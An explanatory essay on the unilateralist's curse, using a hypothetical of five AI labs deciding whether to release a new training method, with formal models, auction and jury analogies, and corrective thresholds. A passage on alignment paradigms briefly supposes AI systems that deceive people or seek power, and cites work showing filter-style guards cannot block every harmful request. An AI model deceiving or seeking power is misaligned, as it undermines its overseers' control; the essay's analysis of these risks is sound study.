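# The Unilateralist's Curse in Safety-Motivated Technology Decisions

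## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act alone on their own estimate of the common good. Even if every member is well-meaning and careful, the group can take harmful steps more often than its typical member would.

In a hypothetical case that later sections return to, five AI labs each work out how to build a new kind of AI system, and each could publish the method. Four of them withhold it because they conclude that release would do more harm than good, since the method would also help careless developers build more powerful systems. The fifth lab has looked at much the same evidence but thinks the new system is safer than the ones in use today, and that the sooner developers switch to it, the better. It publishes the method, which is then available to everyone even though the other four labs chose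 to withhold it.

The fifth lab may be right, since the other four can share a mistake. But if labs make many decisions this way, the lab with the most favourable view settles each one, and the most favourable of five views is usually too favourable.

### Terms and assumptions

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) introduced the idea in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They modelled the name on the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to pay more than the thing is worth. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) published a revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, in the journal *Social Epistemology*, with the same mathematical model and more real cases. Their hypothetical examples are structured like the five-lab example. In one, each of twenty nations could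 cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

The *initiative* is the step being considered. Here it is releasing the method, but it could also be funding a research programme or scaling up an architecture. The labs are in a *unilateralist situation*, meaning each can undertake or block the initiative whatever the others think. The initiative's *true value* is what it would add to the common good, which may be negative. Nobody knows the true value, so each lab has only an *estimate*, which is the true value plus some error.

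Suppose, for example, that release would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale, and that the five labs estimate its value at −2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.4 and +0.3. The average estimate is exactly right, but it takes only one lab to release the method. The fifth lab does so because it follows the *naive rule*: act whenever your own estimate is positive, with no allowance for what the others' inaction implies. It is the *deciding actor*, because its choice settles the outcome when nobody else would act.

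The curse depends a good deal on actors following the naive rule. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formal result but objects that people often leave out its dependence on irrational agents. A lab that asked why four competent peers had stayed silent might well lower its own estimate and stay silent too. Bostrom and his co-authors know this, and for this reason they propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less ready to act alone.

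Bostrom and colleagues also assume that every actor aims at the common good and that the actors disagree only about how much the initiative would contribute to it. They deliberately define the common good loosely. It includes the wellbeing of all persons and other morally significant individuals, but it may also depend on how wellbeing is distributed and on things other than wellbeing. The assumption of a shared goal is stronger than it looks. If the fifth lab cared more about cheap medicine and less about the risk of catastrophe than the other four, the five would disagree about what is good, and it would be much less clear that the initiative had a single true value for one of them to overestimate.

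The model assumes that errors are random and symmetric, so each actor is as likely to underestimate the value of an action as to overestimate it. Real developers may be biased in favour of what they have built. Bostrom and colleagues grant that such optimism makes harmful action more likely, but they call it "unrelated to the curse". Optimism can mislead even an actor working alone, whereas the curse arises in a group even when nobody is biased. General pessimism does not remove the curse either. As long as some actor might still overestimate the value by enough to act, the chance that somebody goes ahead rises with the number of actors, though in some cases the two effects may balance.

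Lastly, the model assumes that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. This assumption fits the release of a method quite well, since the published document would be the same whichever lab posted it. It fits the building and running of a system less well, because a lab with good security and a patient testing programme might manage a system built with the new method when a sloppy rival could not. Whether anyone should build the system is then a separate question from whether a particular lab should. If four labs hold back because they doubt their own ability to manage the system, their decisions are little evidence about whether a fifth lab could manage it.

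The model also applies to reversible initiatives, but the problem is worse when an initiative cannot be undone, as when a lab publishes a method. If others can reverse the initiative, the damage is milder, but they must spend resources doing so, some harm may occur before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may waste effort repeatedly undoing each other's actions.

The reverse problem, *spoiling*, can arise when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, so that any one actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him. All do except one giantess, so Baldr remains in the underworld. They also cite treaties that every signatory must ratify, and the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, though they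 acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interest and have little to do with honest error. If the five labs drafted a common safety standard that took effect only if all of them signed, the outcome would depend on the lab with the lowest estimate of the standard's value, and the group would reject good standards too often. This is formally the same curse with the sign reversed, which is a reason not to read the argument as a general case for inaction.

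### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

Both versions of the paper describe how Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". The rabbits became the country's most hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as one of the clearer cases of harm. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, and one person doing so was enough to cause the damage.

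Later genetic work supports the view that one person was responsible, but it also complicates the example. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits, 62 of them from the Australian mainland. The team found that 57 of the mainland rabbits belonged to one genetic group, spread over thousands of kilometres, and traced it to the 24 rabbits that reached Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. Rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year. However, historical records also show more than 90 importations before Austin's, at least 30 per cent of them reported as releases into the wild, and none set off the invasion. The earlier animals were mostly domestic, while Austin's had wild ancestry, which probably suited them better to the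 country.

Others had released rabbits without disaster, and the record up to 1859 supported Austin's estimate, so he was hardly the one optimist among many people who had decided against it. The harm also depended on whose rabbits they were, which is hard to square with the assumption that it does not matter who acts. The other attraction he mentioned, "a spot of hunting", is not obviously the common good. The case shows how much damage one person can do when nobody is in a position to stop him, but it is a rather weak example of the curse in the strict sense.

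The hydrogen bomb is a closer example. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. There may have been five: The Christian Science Monitor lists the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite and kept the public from examining it. They had an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland, who said all his information came from unclassified sources. They recognised that publishing it might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the weapon, but judged that the benefit of undermining the secrecy was greater.

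The events that followed show why restraining one actor may achieve little. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law, a federal judge blocked the article in March 1979. During the dispute, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out where the secret had already been published. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in his own letter, which another newspaper printed. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979.

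Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to tell whether it was a mistake. The governments presumably kept the secret partly for their own advantage, in which case their silence was weaker evidence about the common good than the silence of four well-meaning labs would be.

### Paradigms, alignment and capability spillover

The fifth lab assumes that one kind of AI could be safer than another. A *paradigm* is a basic way of building AI systems, defined by an architecture (how the system's parts fit together) and a training method. Developers of today's leading systems largely share one paradigm. They train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers, and then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats this sequence as the standard method, which most attempts to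 make a system safe by design depart from.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because a system's aims come out of training instead of being written in line by line. A system can behave well in every test its developers thought of and still have picked up a tendency they didn't intend. The concern grows as systems become more powerful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to build AI, describes the problem as keeping a system's objectives compatible with human welfare as its capabilities increase.

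Some paradigms might make this easier. If people could read a system's internal workings, for example, its developers would have a better chance of noticing an unwanted aim before it mattered. Another approach is to build a system that has no aims. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, which they call "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, and they try to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two. The system would answer questions by estimating probabilities as well as it can, with no freedom to choose its output for any other purpose, and its training would discourage it from forming goals. If that worked, there would be much less reason to fear that it might deceive people or seek power.

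Informed people disagree about whether it would work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) disputes one proposed use, in which a Scientist AI guards a more powerful and less trustworthy system by screening the requests that reach it. The paper offers proofs that such a filter cannot reliably block every harmful request. If the guard were instead as capable as the system it guarded, and cost about as much to run, there might be no reason to use the untrusted system at all. This leaves open whether a Scientist AI would be safe when used alone, but it shows how two competent groups can look at the same design and reach the differing estimates on which the curse depends.

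Estimates might also vary because of *capability spillover*, the extent to which work done for safety also makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. Bengio and his co-authors want their system to accelerate science and to serve as a research tool for building smarter AI safely. These uses are benefits if the system proves safe, but drawbacks if it does not or if other developers take the useful parts and drop the precautions. The value of releasing a new paradigm therefore depends on how much safer it really is, how many developers would switch to it, and how much it would strengthen the systems of those who did not. The fifth lab has to guess at all three, and even a sensible lab can be too hopeful about any one of them.

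### Recklessness, self-interest and races

Some writers use the term more loosely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI development may fall under the curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". This danger is real but somewhat different from the one in the original model, where all five labs are equally cautious and apply the same rule. There, the lab that acts is the one whose estimate happened to be too optimistic by the most, and a different lab might be the most optimistic about the next method. A reckless lab would tend to be the one that acts each time, and the others could deal with much of the problem by restraining it. Under the curse there is no such lab to restrain, so all of them have to change how they decide.

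Self-interest is a separate cause of bad decisions. An actor who wants profit or prestige may do harm even when he estimates the damage accurately, because what is good for him is bad for everybody else. Bostrom and colleagues mention such cases in a note and set them aside. Actual labs have investors and rivals, so self-interest and the curse will often occur together, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which of them led to a given release. The fifth lab's good intentions would remove the problem of self-interest but not the curse.

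An arms race differs again because it is driven by the fear of coming second. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, competitors facing very uncertain and harmful outcomes would normally do well to wait, but a large prize for the winner makes waiting less attractive. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, yet press on because it expects the others to press on. Suppose the fifth lab could be assured that none of the other four would ever release the method. A racing lab would then lose much of its reason to hurry, but a lab under the curse would see a stronger case for releasing the method, because it thinks the world needs it and nobody else will provide it.

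## How separate judgements add up to too much action

A single set of made-up estimates can show that five careful labs might release a harmful method, but not how often they would. Bostrom and colleagues use a small mathematical model to work that out. In the model, N actors each consider the same initiative, whose true value is V*. Each actor's estimate is V* plus an error. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error would not help anyone guess another's. They all come from the same distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

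Suppose V* is negative, so that nobody should act. An actor who follows the naive rule acts if its estimate is above zero, which happens only if its error is larger than −V*. If V* is −1, for example, the error has to be larger than +1. The probability of an error that large is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The group avoids the mistake only if every member avoids it. Each actor holds back with probability F(−V*), and because the errors are independent, the probability that all of them hold back is F(−V*) to the power N. The probability that at least one acts is therefore

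P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues then assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of errors fall between −1 and 1. If releasing the method has a true value of −1, a single lab wrongly releases it 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one lab releases it is 29 per cent with two labs, 49.9 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty. (In the published article, the chance passes 50 per cent with four actors, but the formula gives just under that.) With five labs, somebody releases the method more often than not, even though each lab decides correctly 84 per cent of the time.

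Bostrom and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one actor going ahead approaches 1 as the number of actors grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look good. In that case, nobody acts.

Five labs very rarely make the opposite mistake of withholding a good method. A method with a true value of +1 stays unpublished only if all five labs underestimate it by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A single lab would withhold it 16 per cent of the time. The 58 per cent is the chance that at least one of five labs releases a given harmful method, not the chance that a released method is harmful. If half of all new methods have a true value of +1 and half have a true value of −1, five labs following the naive rule would release nearly all the good ones and 58 per cent of the bad ones,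 so about 37 per cent of the released methods would be harmful. With one lab deciding, 16 per cent would be. The curse more than doubles the share of harmful releases in this example, but most releases are still good.

The damage also depends on how harmful the initiative is. At least one of five labs will almost certainly release a method with a true value of −0.1, but the release does little harm. The chance that any of them releases one with a true value of −3 is less than 1 per cent. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens, is greatest when the true value is close to −1, where it is 0.58 for five labs and 0.16 for a single lab. The curse therefore does the most damage when the harm is about as large as a typical error. Careful people hardly ever release anything catastrophic by mistake, provided that their errors are small compared with the catastrophe.

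### The spread of estimates

The spread of the actors' errors contributes as much to the curse as the number of actors, though explanations usually focus on the number. The table gives the chance that at least one lab releases a method with a true value of −1, for three standard deviations of the labs' errors. The second column gives the average largest error in the group, in standard deviations.

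| Labs | Average highest error | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4% | 29% | 52% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11% | 58% | 84% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 21% | 82% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |

Five labs with a spread of 0.5 are less likely to release the harmful method than one lab with a spread of 1. Five labs with a spread of 2 are slightly more likely to release it than ten labs with a spread of 1. Better evidence would therefore help considerably even if every lab kept following the naive rule.

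The second column shows why the fifth lab need not be foolish. It estimated the value of release at +0.3 when the true value was −1, an error of 1.3. The highest of five normal errors averages 1.16, so an error of 1.3 is ordinary for the most optimistic of five labs. The average highest error grows slowly after that, reaching only about 2.5 with a hundred labs. Adding a second or third lab raises that average far more than adding a twenty-first.

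Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. One of his answers is tail risks, which are small chances of extremely bad outcomes. There is little data about such outcomes, so people rely on theoretical models, and different models lead them to very different views. He writes that "the curse bites harder" in those conditions. These conditions correspond to the right-hand column of the table, and a new AI paradigm probably belongs there because there is no record of past cases to check an estimate against.

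The model gives every actor the same spread, but real labs probably differ. Suppose four labs have a spread of 0.5 and the fifth has a spread of 2. The first four together have about a 9 per cent chance of releasing the harmful method, while the fifth has a 31 per cent chance by itself. The chance that at least one lab releases it is 37 per cent, mostly because of the fifth lab, whose judgement is the least reliable. The fifth lab is no more optimistic than the others on average, since it underestimates as often as it overestimates, but its underestimates have no effect because the other labs were not going to act anyway.

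It can also be hard to say what N is. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the more journalists know a secret, the more likely it is to come out, since one willing outlet is enough. With gene drives, a technique that makes an altered gene spread through a wild population, a person could release an altered organism or publish the instructions for making one, and different people may be able to do each. N also grows as costs fall. The original geoengineering example has twenty technologically advanced nations, but Armstrong thinks most cities could afford such a project.

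### Auctions and juries

Economists had studied much the same problem in auctions. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, and their experts' estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to win, so it tends to pay too much.

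*On Competitive Bidding* develops a formal model that supports the engineers' hypothesis. A company's estimates may be correct on average across all the tracts it bids for but too high for the tracts it wins, because it tends to lose the ones it has undervalued. Similarly, a lab's past judgements of new methods might be unbiased overall, while its judgements of the methods that it alone chose to release were mostly too favourable.

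Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, identify the two factors in the table, uncertainty about the value and the number of bidders. In their account, bidders usually offer somewhat less than they think the item is worth, and the winner loses money only if it has overestimated by more than this discount. Following the naive rule is like bidding the full amount that one's experts suggest, with no discount.

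Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the worse version, the winner pays more than the item is worth, and in the milder one, it makes a smaller profit than it expected. The milder version also applies to labs deciding whether to release a method. If the method's true value is +1, the highest of five estimates averages about +2.2, so the most optimistic lab will usually be disappointed even when release was the right decision.

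The unilateralist's curse differs from the winner's curse in auctions. A winning bidder pays for its own mistake, whereas a bad release harms everyone. Thaler also explains that more rivals give a bidder reason both to bid higher, because it must offer more to win, and to bid lower, because winning becomes stronger evidence that it has overestimated the value. The engineers asked how a company should feel if it won against 50 others, and answered "Ill." An actor who cares only about the common good has no need to outbid anyone, because the benefit is the same if another lab releases a good method, so a larger number of others is simply a reason to be more careful.

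Many judgements make the outcome worse here, yet large groups have a reputation for good judgement. That reputation rests partly on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a jury must choose between two verdicts. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors make their mistakes independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse, in a sense, the "obverse" of this theorem. They describe Condorcet's result in terms of the group's average estimate, although the theorem concerns majority votes.

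The five labs meet Condorcet's conditions, since each is right 84 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. If they voted, the harmful method would be released only if at least three of them badly overestimated its value, whereas under the naive rule one is enough. Averaging their estimates would also help. The error of the average has a standard deviation of about 0.45 with five labs and 0.22 with twenty, while the expected highest error rises from 1.16 to 1.87. Each additional lab therefore makes the group's estimate more accurate if the labs pool their estimates, but makes a bad release more likely if they don't.

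### Errors that actors share

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption in the model. AI labs read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire people with similar training. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors and many expert panels also share their evidence. Jurors all see one body of evidence rather than each observing the crime separately, so if that evidence is misleading, it may mislead all of them. Adding jurors makes the majority better at interpreting the evidence, but the majority's chance of being right cannot exceed the chance that the evidence points to the correct verdict.

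One benefit of shared errors is that they weaken the curse. Suppose each lab's error still has a standard deviation of 1, but half its variance (the standard deviation squared) comes from a source common to all five labs. The chance that at least one lab releases a method with a true value of −1 then falls from 58 to about 41 per cent, roughly the same as for three fully independent labs. If all five always made exactly the same error, they would act as one lab, and the chance would be 16 per cent.

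But shared errors also make it harder for a group to correct itself. If errors are independent, the average of enough estimates can get as close to the truth as needed. If half the variance is shared, the standard deviation of the error is still about 0.7 times that of a single estimate, even after averaging a thousand estimates. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) gives an extreme example, in which more than a hundred agents each receive a private clue with a two-thirds chance of being right, and everybody follows the first hundred, the "Senate". The chance that a Senate of a hundred is wrong is tiny, but it stays the same however many agents follow it. If there were only three senators, and they voted, they would be wrong about a quarter of the time. Similarly, if dozens of labs relied on the same three outside evaluators, the labs' judgement would be no more reliable than the evaluators'.

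A bias that every lab shares is even worse. Suppose a popular safety test overrates the new method, so that every lab's estimate is 0.5 too high. A single lab's chance of wrongly releasing the method rises from 16 to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five independent labs does so rises from 58 to 84 per cent. If the test made estimates 1.2 too high, the typical lab would put the method's value at +0.2, and most labs would favour release. Voting would not correct this error, and adding voters would make the labs more confident in the wrong answer.

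It may be hard to find judges who are both well informed and independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. This tension might arise among labs because the people best able to judge a new training method are those who know the field, and they learned much of what they know from one another.

### Reversible steps and repeated chances

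Being able to undo an initiative reduces the harm from a mistake but does not make the mistake less likely. If five labs could withdraw a released system quickly enough to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, the expected loss from an initiative with a true value of −1 would drop from 0.58 to about 0.06. This is less than the expected loss with one lab that could not reverse its decision.

Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule but also flags possible side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though many others are running similar searches, which seems like a reason to hold back. Developing a drug takes many further stages, and several of them are designed to find side effects.

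Suppose the model includes one such check, an independent reviewer who is no better at judging than the labs and has to approve whatever any of the five puts forward. If each method gets only one review, a method with a true value of −1 gets through about 9 per cent of the time, down from 58 per cent. A method with a true value of +1 still gets through about 84 per cent of the time, as often as it would if a single lab decided. The review has to happen before a lab posts the method publicly, because posting is irreversible.

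Armstrong contrasts the drug case with leaded petrol, which arrived in the 1920s, when governments were poorly equipped to detect and control pollution. He also warns about large technology companies, which can give a new product to many people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, regulators are unlikely to get rid of it. A smaller company's product is easier to regulate afterwards, so he thinks smaller companies need to worry less about the curse.

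Reversibility reduces the problem, but repeated decisions make it worse, because a lab that decides not to publish can later change its mind, while one that publishes cannot take it back. If a lab considers the same harmful method five times, with a fresh and independent error each time, it has a 58 per cent chance of releasing it at some point. This is the same as the chance that at least one of five labs releases it when each decides once. If five labs each consider it four times, the chance of release rises to 97 per cent, the same as for twenty labs deciding once.

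These figures are too high for most real cases, since a lab that goes back to the same evidence will probably repeat much of the same error. If it repeats the error exactly, reconsidering adds no risk. New evidence might even reduce the risk by narrowing the spread. If the spread fell from 1 to 0.5 before the labs reviewed the method again, the chance that any of the five would release it at that review would be only 11 per cent. The danger is that labs will reconsider often without learning much in between, for instance because they have new managers or the mood in the industry has changed.

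Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which one person did reconsider. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but at first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The case fits the model only in part, because the war changed the value of speaking out as well as Rotblat's estimate of it, but his decision to keep the secret still lasted only as long as he agreed with it.

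Labs also face many different decisions. Given ten harmful methods, each with a true value of −1, a single lab would release one or two on average, while five labs would release about six between them.

### When any actor can block

The same arithmetic applies to spoiling. If a common safety standard with a true value of +1 needs all five labs' signatures, each lab has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, so the chance that at least one refuses is 58 per cent. A harmful standard with a true value of −1 would pass only if all five labs overestimated its value by more than 1, which would happen about once in 10,000 cases.

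Giving every lab a veto over the release of new methods would stop nearly all the harmful releases, but it would also block 58 per cent of the methods with a true value of +1. If good and bad methods were equally common and had equally large effects, giving every lab a veto would lead to the same expected loss as letting any lab publish. A veto makes more sense when the harms are larger or more frequent than the benefits, or when a lab can propose a rejected method again later but nobody can withdraw a published one.

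Armstrong notes that when any one of many actors can block a project, each should instead raise its estimate of the benefits. The same five labs could easily face both situations at once, and so have reason to distrust both their optimism about a new method and their pessimism about a standard that any one of them could block.

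## Corrections an actor can make alone

A lab that knows about the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone, and Bostrom and colleagues argue that it should. Under their *principle of conformity*, an actor who cares about the common good and is in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or spoil the initiative alone, "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone knows how the estimates have turned out. A policy lifts the curse if, when every member of a group follows it, the curse does not cause the group to undertake too many or too few initiatives on average.

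This standard removes a bias but not ordinary error. A single lab with no peers is free of the curse, yet it still releases some harmful methods. The standard also assumes that every actor complies. If one of the five labs adopts the best correction described below and the other four keep using the naive rule, the chance that at least one lab releases the harmful method falls only from 58 to about 51 per cent. Most of the benefit comes when the other labs adopt the correction too.

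The principle of conformity does not require actors to think alike. An actor can follow it by revising their beliefs about the initiative, or by restricting only their actions. Most of these methods work only if actors recognise that they are in a unilateralist situation, though they do not always need to know who the other actors are.

### Learning from disagreement

If the fifth lab hears that the other four have decided against release, and it thinks them competent and honest, it should treat their decisions as evidence about the method and move its estimate towards theirs. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this idea in 1976. As Bostrom and colleagues summarise the theorem, rational people who started with the same probabilities, before seeing any evidence, cannot disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone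 knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Five labs that met these conditions would share a single estimate, so none would be more optimistic than the rest.

Real labs are unlikely to meet these conditions. Two labs may have held different views about AI long before either saw this method, and Bostrom and colleagues call the assumption of identical starting points problematic. Honest estimates are also hard to make common knowledge among rivals, or among labs that don't know who else has found the method. A lab might be unable to explain its worries without revealing the method it wants to keep secret. Disagreement often persists even after everyone has seen and discussed the main facts. For these reasons, Bostrom and colleagues also look for corrections that work without communication.

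### Supposing that your choice decides the matter

The fifth lab's decision matters only if no other lab would release the method. It should therefore ask what release would be worth assuming its own decision settles the matter, which means assuming that four other labs have considered the method and judged against releasing it. A careful bidder at an auction reasons the same way, offering no more than the item would be worth given that the bid wins. Economists call this bid shading.

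Bostrom and colleagues write the adjustment as an application of Bayes's rule:

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) P(V*) / P(win)

Here "win" means being the deciding actor. P(V*) is the prior probability of each possible true value, and P(win | V*) is the probability that the actor would be the deciding one if that value were the true one. The other actors are more likely to hold back when an initiative is bad, so supposing that they have all held back shifts belief towards lower values.

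In their worked example, the true values of initiatives and the actors' errors are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On these assumptions, even a lab with no peers should halve its estimate, because on average half of a high estimate is due to error. The fifth lab's estimate of +0.3 would become +0.15. Halving an estimate never changes its sign, so a lab on its own should still act on any positive estimate.

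Suppose each of the other four labs would release the method if its own estimate were positive. If the fifth lab assumes that none of them would release it, its best guess falls from +0.15 to about −0.7. It should then keep the method to itself, even though it has learned nothing from the others and is only working out what their inaction would imply.

The figure of −0.7 applies when the other four follow the naive rule. If they are cautious too, their inaction is weaker evidence, because their estimates may have been positive but too low for them to act. The best shared *action threshold* is the estimate at which an actor who supposes that all the others are below it should expect the initiative to be worth zero. Bostrom and colleagues put this threshold at 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five and 1.51 for ten. The table compares labs that use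 these thresholds with labs that follow the naive rule. "Wrong release" means releasing a method with a true value of −1, and "wrong withholding" means withholding one with a true value of +1.

| Labs | Threshold | Wrong release, naive rule | Wrong release, threshold | Wrong withholding, naive rule | Wrong withholding, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 3% | 10% |
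| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | under 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82% | 6% | under 0.1% | 3% |

When labs use the thresholds, both kinds of mistake become rarer as the number of labs grows. At least one of ten labs will usually make a very high estimate of a good method's value, but rarely of a bad one's. Adding labs therefore helps if they act only on very high estimates, whereas it does harm under the naive rule. In the worked example, a single lab obtains 71 per cent of the benefit that labs with perfect knowledge would obtain. Five labs obtain about 53 per cent under the naive rule and 83 per cent with the threshold.

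The correction also blocks some beneficial methods, since five labs using the threshold withhold one in twenty methods with a true value of +1. It is well worth this loss when good and bad initiatives are about equally common and equally large, as in the example, but it would be less worthwhile if nearly all new methods were beneficial.

The reasoning is reversed for spoiling. If a common safety standard needs the signatures of all five labs, each lab should assume that the other four want to sign and that its own estimate is the lowest. It should then refuse only if that estimate is below −1.13. If all five labs did this, the chance that at least one blocks a standard with a true value of +1 would drop from 58 to 8 per cent.

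### What the calculation requires

To use the optimal threshold, each actor must know the range of values that such initiatives usually have, the spread of the actors' errors, and the number of actors. The errors must also be independent, and all actors must use the same strategy. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a note that real actors will probably start from different assumptions, hold overlapping information, and be unsure how many others there are. They say a model could include all of this but would be far more complex.

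Misjudging the number of labs matters much less than misjudging the size of their errors. If five labs wrongly thought there were only two of them and used a threshold of 0.54, they would release the harmful method 27 per cent of the time. If they thought there were ten and used 1.51, they would release it 3 per cent of the time but withhold the good one 16 per cent of the time. Either mistake leaves them much better off than the naive rule would. But if they used 1.13 and their errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, at least one lab would release the harmful method 54 per cent of the time. A lab could easily underestimate its errors in this way if it felt confident about a new kind of system but had no record of past judgements to check itself against.

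Correcting for the curse can make labs too cautious when they share errors. If all five labs always make the same error, the inaction of the other four gives the fifth no new information, and there is no curse to correct. Labs that used the threshold of 1.13 anyway would withhold a method with a true value of +1 about 55 per cent of the time. A lab therefore has to judge how independent its peers' opinions are of its own before it lowers its estimate.

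The calculation also assumes that the initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it. When rivals are racing and each thinks the outcome depends on who finishes first, the advice can reverse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a developer who believes its safeguards are better than its rival's. The worse such a developer expects a catastrophe to be, the lower its threshold for going first, so the most worried actors have the strongest incentive to hurry. The paper presents this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The developer acts because it expects a less careful rival to act if it waits, whereas the threshold of 1.13 applies to a lab that can keep the method unreleased by holding back.

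Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that many people could carry out the full calculation, because people have limited ability to compute and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number that different actors can compare. They conclude that the approach might typically be infeasible. They seem right about the exact threshold, but judging by the figures for labs that miscount their peers, even a rough allowance could help a good deal if it is large enough for the uncertainty involved.

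### Why rational actors abandon the naive rule

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game. It uses a case from Bostrom and colleagues in which scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Each scientist can write a paper about it or stay silent, and the paper is published if at least one writes it. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad. Each scientist receives a private signal, which is evidence pointing one way or the other that is right with probability p. The scientists all want the same outcome and cannot communicate.

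Suppose that everyone follows the naive rule and writes the paper whenever the signal is favourable. A scientist with a favourable signal can affect the outcome only if all the others stay silent, and under the naive rule they stay silent only if all their signals are unfavourable. With n scientists, the probability that publication is good is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n−2))

If signals are right 75 per cent of the time, this probability is 25 per cent for three scientists, less than 4 per cent for five, and less than one in a million for fifteen. A rational scientist would not publish at those odds, so the naive rule cannot be an *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own.

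The argument does not depend much on the scientists starting with the same opinion. One of five scientists might have been 90 per cent sure, before receiving any signal, that publication would be good. If she then receives a favourable signal and infers four unfavourable ones from the others' silence, she should end up only 25 per cent sure. The essay makes this point against Bostrom and colleagues' emphasis on identical starting points. The naive rule would survive only if differences of opinion were larger than this, or signals weaker.

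It might seem that everyone should simply stay silent. But if everyone always stayed silent, silence would reveal nothing about their signals, and a scientist with a favourable one would have good reason to publish. That would restore the naive rule, and with it the reason for silence. The way out is for each scientist to publish only sometimes after a favourable signal. The others' silence is then mild evidence against publication, just strong enough to cancel the favourable signal and leave the scientist indifferent between publishing and not. When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the probability of publishing on a favourable signal is

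(k − 1) / (p(1 + k) − 1), where k = (p / (1 − p))^(1/(n−1))

With fifteen scientists and signals that are 75 per cent accurate, k is about 1.08 and the probability is about 15 per cent. In a note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe much the same strategy for actors who each see a red or green light that is right 75 per cent of the time. The more actors there are, the less often each should act on a green light.

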